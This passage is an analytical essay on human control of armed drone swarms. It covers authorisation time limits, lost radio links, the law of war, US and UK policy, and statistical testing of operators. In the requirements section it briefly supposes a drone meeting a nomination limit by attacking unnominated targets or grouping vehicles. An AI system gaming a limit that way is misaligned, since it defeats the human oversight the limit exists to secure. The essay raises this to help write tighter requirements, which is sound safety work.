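Suppose a commander clears 20 armed drones at noon to attack armoured vehicles around a crossroads. A reconnaissance flight has just shown that no civilians are there. At 12:05 the swarm loses radio contact, and its instructions are to continue until its permission runs out. At 12:20 a bus carrying 30 people fleeing the fighting stops at the crossroads, next to an armoured vehicle.

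If the commander authorised attacks for ten minutes from 12:00, permission ran out at 12:10 and the drones are already on their way home. If the authorisation was for two hours, they are still permitted to attack the vehicle beside the bus until 14:00. The commander saw the same picture and judged it correctly in both cases, but the longer authorisation lets the drones keep acting on that judgement after it has stopped being true.

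A ten-minute authorisation that starts at noon would still be in force if a bus arrived at 12:07. If civilians arrive at random, on average every T minutes, the chance that some arrive during an authorisation of t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/T). At a crossroads where they arrive once an hour on average, the chance is about 15 per cent for ten minutes and 86 per cent for two hours. On an empty plain where they arrive once a day on average, the chance for two hours is only about 8 per cent, lower than for ten minutes at the crossroads. A commander therefore needs to know how quickly a place changes as well as how it looks when the authorisation starts.

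The short authorisation has a military disadvantage. If an enemy column reaches the crossroads at 12:30, only the swarm with the two-hour authorisation can attack it. To cover two hours, the commander would have to renew the ten-minute authorisation 11 times, and each renewal needs a link. An enemy who knew this could protect the column by jamming the swarm for ten minutes.

The length of an authorisation also determines what the drones do if they receive no further messages. They stop attacking under a short one, as they do when a reviewer has to approve each target, but continue under a long one, as they do when a reviewer has only a veto. A two-hour authorisation could also protect the bus if attacks had to end two minutes after any loss of contact, but jamming would then be as effective as it is under a short authorisation. The drones could instead use their own sensors to detect people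 and hold their fire. That might work for a bus on an open road but not for a family sheltering under trees.

### What the law asks of people who plan an attack

The law of war places its duties on people, not on weapons. Its main rules on attacks are in the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, and Boulanin and colleagues explain how they apply to autonomous weapons. Distinction means that people may direct attacks only at combatants, civilians directly taking part in the fighting, and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions are the practical steps that give effect to the other two rules. Those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and must choose weapons and methods that keep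 civilian harm to a minimum. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be disproportionate.

At noon, distinction is easy to judge because armoured vehicles are military by nature. Proportionality is harder because it depends on how long the authorisation lasts. The commander can reasonably expect little harm to civilians at an empty crossroads over ten minutes, but for a two-hour authorisation has to consider everyone likely to pass through by 14:00. Boulanin and colleagues add that software could not finish this assessment later, because there is no fixed rate of exchange between lives and tanks, and a person has to judge what would be excessive in the particular situation.

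A lost link matters most for the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. Suppose that at 12:20 a passing aircraft reports the bus to the commander, who still cannot reach the swarm. The commander now knows that the attack should stop but cannot stop it. A defence lawyer could argue that the law requires only feasible precautions, and that none was feasible at 12:20. That may well be right, but the question is then what the commander could have done at noon. If the commander knew that jamming was likely, a ten-minute timer or a rule to stop on losing contact was a feasible precaution then, and it would be hard to justify choosing neither.

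Boulanin and colleagues go further. They think users must keep the ability to supervise the weapon and switch it off wherever there is a clear risk that circumstances will change, which they say rules out unsupervised use in all but the most static and predictable settings. Such supervision requires staff, and they cite a formula by Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the safe number of people, which is one for each vehicle, one for each payload, and a safety officer. Twenty drones with one payload each would need 41 people, one more than 20 aircraft needed under the older British system of two operators each. The trials described earlier suggest that far fewer people can keep a swarm flying, but the formula helps to explain why limits set in advance, such as a timer that needs no operator, appeal to a force that is short of staff.

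### One attack or many

How much the commander can approve at noon depends partly on whether the mission counts as one attack or 20. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, which leaves unclear when a swarm's attack begins. On one reading, a new attack begins each time a drone detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues argue instead that the attack begins when somebody activates the weapon, because from then on anything in the area that fits the target profile is in direct danger. They cite a 1982 survey on landmines, in which military lawyers generally felt that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers somebody.

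If the mission is a single attack, one approval can cover all 20 strikes, and the commander may weigh the total harm against the total advantage. Britain has some stake in this reading because, when it ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that military advantage means the advantage from the attack as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. But weighing totals could allow a strike that nobody would approve separately. Suppose a commander expects 19 strikes to destroy isolated tanks without harming civilians, and one to destroy a tank beside a bus and kill 30 people. Thirty deaths might look acceptable against 20 tanks, but would almost certainly be excessive for one. The protocol blocks the worst use of this reasoning by forbidding bombardments that treat clearly separate targets in a town as a single objective.

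If every strike is a separate attack, somebody has to judge each one. Nobody can do that before launch for vehicles that no drone has found yet, so an approval given then could cover only targets the commander already knew about. That would rule out most missions in which a swarm hunts for targets without a link. Yet this apparently stricter reading may also exempt the launch from the duties that apply to attacks, because no attack exists until a drone selects a target. By the time those duties apply, nobody is in contact with the drone.

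For this reason, treating activation as the start of the attack is probably safer for civilians, provided the attack stays small. One approval can reasonably cover eight lorries on one road for ten minutes, since the commander has seen them and knows roughly what is around them. It is much harder to argue that two hours of searching over 100 square kilometres is a single attack. The ICRC's proposed limits on duration, area and scale are meant to keep a person's judgement tied to a specific attack.

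### Whether advance limits are human control

People who regard advance limits as human control point out that armed forces have relied on them for decades. A crew that fires a missile at a ship beyond the horizon often cannot call it back, yet most people would say the crew controls the attack. Boulanin and colleagues found that for every autonomous weapon then in service, people decided where, when and for how long it operated and what it could attack. The British policy of 2022 accepts this kind of control, and Carns used the missile comparison in his 2026 interview. A good limit can even be better than a live veto, because fatigue and jamming do not affect a timer.

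Critics reply that a decision made before anybody knows the facts is not a decision about those facts. The commander at noon decided to attack vehicles at an empty crossroads but made no decision about a bus. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) calls for a treaty to ban weapons that operate without meaningful human control. Boulanin and colleagues insist that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use, which counts against the British practice of counting human involvement across a weapon's whole life. Enemark's point about mercy also applies here. Designers might program a drone to hold its fire when it detects a white flag, but a drone out of contact cannot adapt to a surrender that nobody foresaw.

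The critics' best comparison is the landmine. Somebody chooses where to lay it, its trigger crudely limits the type of target, and fences and warning signs are meant to keep people away. These measures failed to protect civilians, and in 1997 states agreed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines. However, a mine can stay active for years, while a missile usually reaches a known target within minutes. The dispute therefore seems to depend on how much time passes between the decision and the explosion, and on how much the person knew about the target. A swarm given ten minutes to attack a column that the commander has seen is much like a missile, while one given two hours to attack whatever it finds is closer to a mobile minefield.

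Neither side can apply its principle without exceptions. Every commander acts on information that is at least slightly old, and at Minab it was years old. On the other side, few people would accept a one-month limit just because someone had set it in advance.

Some of the experts Boulanin and colleagues consulted thought that better technology would gradually reduce the control people need to exercise during an attack, while others thought that the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted that, as a minimum, users should control the weapon's limits, its surroundings and how people interact with it. If a force expects to lose contact with the weapon, it ought to tighten the other two controls by setting a shorter mission over a smaller and emptier area. A force that wants swarms mainly for heavily jammed areas will find that restrictive, because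 those are often the places where it most wants long searches.

### Three countries and one set of rules

Britain has begun working on such rules with its allies. In the Army Warfighting Experiment 2026, British, American and Australian troops spent three weeks near Copehill Down, a training village on Salisbury Plain. They planned for two weeks and then took turns flying missions. Information collected by a British swarm went to a British server, which passed it straight to the American and Australian servers. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) presents this sharing as the main achievement.

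The three countries also had to agree what their swarms were allowed to do, which the team compared to giving orders to a soldier. The army did not publish the rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included a time limit or an instruction for lost contact. The army had clearly considered lost contact, since it described swarms with artificial intelligence as a way to get round an enemy's jamming. It also wrote that people must remain responsible for what happens, which is a weaker condition than requiring that people be able to stop it.

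Agreement may be harder to reach for armed swarms. Britain and Australia have ratified the protocol that contains the rules on attacks. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same rules as customary law. Suppose a British drone spots a vehicle at 12:04 and an American drone receives the sighting and attacks at 12:30. If British rules allow an attack up to ten minutes after a sighting and American rules allow two hours, the attack breaks the British limit but not the American one. The partners could apply the strictest rule to everyone, but the whole force would then have to stop when the first permission ran out. Or they could attach an expiry time to each sighting, after which no partner's drone could use it to attack.

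The partners also shared images for training their software to recognise objects. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards called collecting them "a mammoth task", and dividing it among three armies clearly saves each of them work. But if all three train their software on the same misleading images, comparing one country's swarm with another's would be a poor way to find the resulting errors.

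## Writing human control as a requirement and testing it

Engineers make a promise checkable by writing it as a requirement, with a named function, a condition, a measurable threshold and a test. A car buyer might require that the brakes stop the car (the function) from 100 kilometres an hour on a dry road with a full load (the condition) within 45 metres (the threshold), and that an inspector measure the distance in ten stops (the test). If any of these is missing, the buyer and the manufacturer may be unable to settle a disagreement about whether the brakes are good enough.

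In a 2019 press release, the agency promised that the human would remain "firmly in control of the system". This specified only a function, control, and described it loosely. The agency gave no conditions under which control had to hold, such as heavy jamming or a shortage of operators, and "firmly" is not a measurable threshold. Without a test, no trial result could have shown that the agency had broken its promise. Nobody would expect thresholds in a press release, but a contract for an armed swarm needs them, and it could build on rules that officials in Washington and London have each written.

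### Directive 3000.09 and the American defence bill

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09), which dates from 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. This requirement is more useful than "firmly in control" because it applies before the weapon exists and specifies what people must contribute. But Liang (2026) notes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. "Appropriate" leaves the threshold open, as "context-appropriate" does in Britain.

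The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge and a co-author of the aircraft-identification experiments described earlier, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but lays out requirements (Breaking Defense, 2023). A department statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the same directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop". If that means a person approves every attack, it is hard to reconcile with Horowitz's account.

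The directive's wording may already have changed. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that President Trump ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. In the memorandum containing the order, Trump also called for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight". He did not specify who would provide that oversight, according to Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026).

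In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would write the requirement into law and add detail, as Liang describes. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its attack, and take manual control if it failed. The weapon would have to give them monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The Pentagon's operational test office would check that weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

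The committee named several functions, a condition and a tester, but its only threshold was that weapons be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures", which a manufacturer could claim for almost any weapon. The test office may also be short of staff, because the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. Another provision would create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be valuable because near misses are likely to be much more common than wrongful attacks and so provide evidence sooner.

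The House committee's version only directs the Pentagon to update its policy, considering many of the same issues, and leaves it more discretion. On 22 October the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include robust safeguards. In December the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a bill, so the Senate committee's rules were not yet law. The previous year's act does contain a policy on waivers for autonomous weapons, which the Institute for Law & AI counts among its notable provisions, but that policy is of limited use while the rule being waived is undefined.

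A law would at least be harder to change than a directive. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Tbilisi, told Small Wars Journal that the executive can have directives "reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without asking Congress. He also doubted that the bill would be enough by itself and warned that it might preserve the appearance of human control while actual control weakened.

### What JSP 936 asks of a project

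The UK Ministry of Defence sets out its rules in *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), which covers everything from personnel software to weapons. The ministry tells each project what to define and prove but lets it set its own numbers. The document contains no thresholds for human control, and the ministry expressly declines to provide a scale of dependability.

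Some of its provisions on human control are quite demanding. For every agreed context of use, a project must state where people are involved and who is accountable, and must review both if the context changes. It must also analyse which tasks fall to people and which to software in every mode, so that people "remain accountable for, and in control of, the effects of the system". If an operator could switch a swarm from individual approval to a veto, the project would have to analyse both modes. It must also set limits on the system's behaviour, which may concern place, time or function.

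The UK Ministry of Defence also requires projects to set clear performance targets for AI components and demonstrate them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Projects must write requirements for the human side of the system, with acceptance criteria. They "should" explain how they will demonstrate each requirement and what counts as acceptable performance, both in tests and in operation. A team that did all this for a swarm would produce much the same four parts as the brake example. But the team chooses its own criteria, so it could also comply by testing whether operators can read the screen in sunlight, without testing how many wrong targets they catch.

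Where AI replaces people, a project may be able to argue that it is no riskier than they were. This is reasonable for the ministry's example, planning a vehicle's route, but it could set a very low standard for reviewing targets, because software that caught 20 per cent of errors would be as good as the hurried reviewer in the earlier example. Projects that cannot meet one of the rules may also adapt it after assessing the extra risk. But the ministry forbids AI where assurance is too uncertain, and a system found behaving outside acceptable bounds must come out of service until someone at the right level has reviewed it.

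Each major part of the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. This officer makes sure the organisation has proper assurance, meaning evidence that justifies confidence in a system, and accepts the risk when developers hand over a system. Each organisation's board sends one of the ministry's most senior civil servants an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by evidence that auditors can check. AI in weapons gets special attention, and the riskiest cases may go to ministers.

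### A requirement for 20 drones and one operator

Suppose the ministry wants to buy an armed swarm of 20 drones that one operator directs, approving each attack. A requirement for human control might include these four parts, with illustrative numbers.

| Function | Condition | Threshold | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator notices a faulty drone | All 20 drones are flying and nominations arrive at the maximum rate | Within 20 seconds, at least 95% of the time | Testers cause faults at random moments, such as a drone leaving its search area |
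| A stop order halts every attack | The drones are spread across the whole search area, under the jamming expected on the mission | Within 5 seconds, at least 99% of the time | Testers call for stops without warning, and one late drone fails the trial |
| The operator rejects false targets | The operator is in the third hour of a shift, at the maximum rate | At least 95% of false targets, and no more than 10% of real ones | Testers plant false targets among the nominations |
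| The swarm limits its nominations | One operator is working alone | No more than eight in ten minutes, or 0.8 a minute | Testers set out too many targets and check that the swarm slows down or calls for another operator |

Thresholds should be based on the consequences of missing them. If a drone strays towards a village at 15 metres a second, the operator may take 20 seconds to notice and 10 to decide, and the stop order may take 5 to arrive. The drone covers 525 metres in those 35 seconds, so the search area should end at least that far from the village. A drone flying at 40 metres a second would cover 1,400 metres. If the village is 300 metres away, the force has to use slower drones, demand faster reactions or search somewhere else.

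The limit of eight nominations follows from the earlier figures. Reviewing eight at 45 seconds each takes six minutes. If directing the swarm takes another minute, the operator is busy for seven minutes in every ten, the level above which people in earlier studies did worse. The drones in the earlier example made 20 nominations in ten minutes. A second person who only reviewed targets could take nine more, bringing the total to 17, and a third would bring it to 26. One operator would therefore be enough over quiet ground, but over busy ground the force would have to add two people or search more slowly.

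The contract would also have to define "slow down". A drone could stay within a limit on nominations by attacking the targets it was not allowed to nominate, or by nominating eight lorries as a single group. The limit therefore has to count vehicles, and the drone has to nominate any vehicles beyond it later or let them go.

The threshold for false targets requires operators both to catch errors and to approve strikes on real tanks. An operator could meet the first requirement alone by rejecting every target, or the second alone by approving every target.

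### How much testing a threshold needs

Catching all 20 false targets planted in a test does not prove that an operator has a perfect catch rate. An operator who catches only 90 per cent of false targets would still catch all 20 about 12 per cent of the time.

To support a catch rate of at least p with 95 per cent confidence, testers need enough planted errors that an operator whose true rate was exactly p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of catching them all. With n planted errors, that means

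pⁿ ≤ 0.05

For a rate of 95 per cent, n is 59, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049 and 58 errors are just too few. For a rate of 99 per cent, n is 299, so a small increase in the standard requires about five times as much testing.

The test can also fail good operators. An operator who catches 97 per cent of errors over the long run has only a 17 per cent chance of catching all 59. Testers can allow some misses if they plant more errors, for example one miss in 93 or two in 124. They must set both numbers before they start, because testers who keep adding errors until the operator passes will eventually pass somebody who should have failed.

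These tests would take a long time to run. If one nomination in 20 is false, as in the earlier example, an operator must review 1,180 nominations to see 59 false targets. At 0.8 a minute that takes about 25 hours, and a test with 299 false targets would take about 125 hours. Testers could shorten the smaller test to two and a half hours by making half the nominations false. But an operator who has just rejected every second target will look closely at the next one, so the short test would probably overstate how well operators catch false targets when they are rare.

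The 59 errors also have to be independent and resemble those of a real mission. Showing an operator 59 pictures of the same tractor tests little more than showing one. An operator who does well by day may do badly in fog or at night, so a force that wanted the same confidence in each of four sets of conditions would need 236 errors. If it shared 60 errors among ten operators, each would see only six, and an operator who catches just 80 per cent of errors would still catch all six about a quarter of the time.

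Testers have to judge the stop order by whether every drone in the swarm obeys in time. If each drone in a swarm of 20 independently does so on 99 per cent of occasions, all 20 do so only 82 per cent of the time. For the whole swarm to reach 99 per cent, each drone can fail only about once in 2,000 orders. Confirming that the swarm meets the 99 per cent threshold would take 299 stop orders without a late drone. Testers could give ten orders per flight and finish in 30 flights, though orders on the same flight would not be fully independent because they share weather and radio conditions.

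Simulators can supply much of this. The UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires projects to analyse and deal with any differences between the test environment and the real system. For a swarm, these would include jamming, bad weather and the operator's fear of missing a tank that might shoot back. The published accounts of the British trials, which involved 20 drones and three operators, contain none of these four measurements, so readers cannot tell from them whether a swarm would pass.

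### Legal review and software that keeps changing

Another check before a weapon enters service is the legal review under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol, the article the campaign group is named after. The review covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare" that a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state's lawyers ask, for example, whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a particular military target.

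The answers in a legal review of a rifle depend mostly on physical properties that hardly change, but for a swarm they also depend on the software, the surroundings and the people. Lawyers might review a swarm on the basis that three operators check its targets. If the force later cut the team to one, the drones would be the same, but the evidence about how targets are checked would no longer apply. A change in the number of operators should prompt at least a check on whether the review still holds.

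Software updates cause the same difficulty more often. An update that teaches the drones to recognise a new type of tank may make the model worse at telling older tanks from tractors, an effect engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore requires projects to test existing behaviour as well as new behaviour after each update. If the swarm were updated every fortnight, repeating the 25-hour test of false targets each time would take about 640 hours a year, so a force under pressure would be tempted to test only the new behaviour.

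Learning during a mission would be even harder to review. If 20 drones each learned from what they saw, they could end the week with 20 slightly different models, none of which the lawyers had considered. The ministry advises projects to plan how they will control and assure such learning. The simplest way would be to let the drones collect data in the field but update their software only at base, after the update has been tested.

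Thresholds could help define the "material changes" that, according to the ministry, call for a new review. The ministry could treat an update as material if the swarm then failed any of the four tests or if its scores moved by more than a set amount. This would give lawyers a signal that did not depend on a developer's opinion of how much had changed, but they would still have to look for changes that the tests were not designed to detect.

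They also have to decide what the weapon is. CSIS argues that the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system, and wants a new definition to cover it. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) thinks the existing American definitions need only an update. This matters for a British swarm that carries no explosives and passes its targets to a gun through the Digital Targeting Web. If lawyers review the drones and the gun separately, they may find nothing wrong with either and miss the software that connects them.

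Article 36 does not oblige a state to publish its reviews or let others check them. The United States, which has not ratified the protocol, reviews its weapons under its own policy. Outsiders in either country usually have to trust that the lawyers had good evidence.

### How ready the ministry is, and who can check

In *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence assessed its own progress by summarising statements from its responsible officers. It described its use of responsible AI practices as at a "formative stage". In every statement, the main challenge was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Some of the ministry's organisations reported that they were not yet using AI, but over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics.

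The UK Ministry of Defence also acknowledged that it was still turning its policy into practical guidance for specific uses. For an armed swarm, that means turning JSP 936 into something like the four thresholds above. The ministry's closing summary was more positive, crediting the officers with "transforming policy into practice" in just under a year. The ministry gave no test results for any system.

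The officers' signatures offer only limited reassurance. According to the ministry, the officers "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers of AI systems". They make sure that their organisation has a process, and other people do the testing. This division of labour is sensible in a large department, but it means that an officer can truthfully report good governance without knowing how many false targets an operator missed. The shortage of experts makes this more likely, because designing a fair test of a swarm takes much the same skills as building one.

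*Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the London charity Action on Armed Violence, argues that secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards raise concerns about human control. The ethics panel had met ten times by October 2025, according to the ministry, but it no longer meets.

Some of the numbers should stay secret, since an enemy who knew that the swarm could nominate only eight targets in ten minutes could set out eight decoys and drive its tanks past. But an enemy would probably gain little from learning that testers had planted 59 false targets in front of ordinary soldiers, and whether the soldiers had passed. In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the armed forces must be "seen to be ethical", with as much transparency as security allows. Publishing the kind of test and whether the system passed would meet that standard without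 revealing the swarm's limits.

If a contractor supplies both the software and the false targets used to test it, the tests can miss errors the contractor didn't anticipate, even if it acts honestly. JSP 936 provides for a separate team to verify a model with its own data, and a buyer could require that team to work for someone other than the manufacturer. The ministry would then need more experts, and it says it already has too few.

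### Meeting the numbers without judgement

A force could meet all four thresholds even if its operators exercised very little judgement. If testers take their false targets from one collection of pictures, operators will learn to recognise those pictures. An operator may press "acknowledge" within two seconds of every alarm out of habit, without looking at the drone. Whoever picks the crew for the test will also want to pick the best one.

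Testers can make each of these harder. They can count an alarm as noticed only if the operator says what is wrong with the drone, and count a rejection only if the operator can explain it. They can pick the crew at random from an ordinary unit and plant errors during exercises without announcing a test. All of this takes time, and operators who know that some nominations are traps may become more suspicious of real ones. That could help until they start rejecting too many real tanks.

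These remedies do not fully answer the objection, because some judgements have no agreed answer to score against. Two experienced officers may disagree about whether destroying a tank justifies the likely death of a farmer working nearby. A tester can check whether the operator saw the farmer, knew that the question arose and asked for advice when in doubt, but cannot mark the final decision right or wrong in the way they could mark the identification of a tractor in a picture. Test scores are also better evidence of tracking than of tracing. To establish tracing, which requires somebody to understand the swarm and accept responsibility for it, a force would have to question the commander and the operator.

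Failing such a test is therefore more informative than passing it. An operator who rejects all 59 false targets may still not be judging them well, but one who approves 30 of them is not controlling what the swarm attacks, even if the policy calls this human control. The operator of the earlier list-only swarm could have passed only by extraordinary luck.
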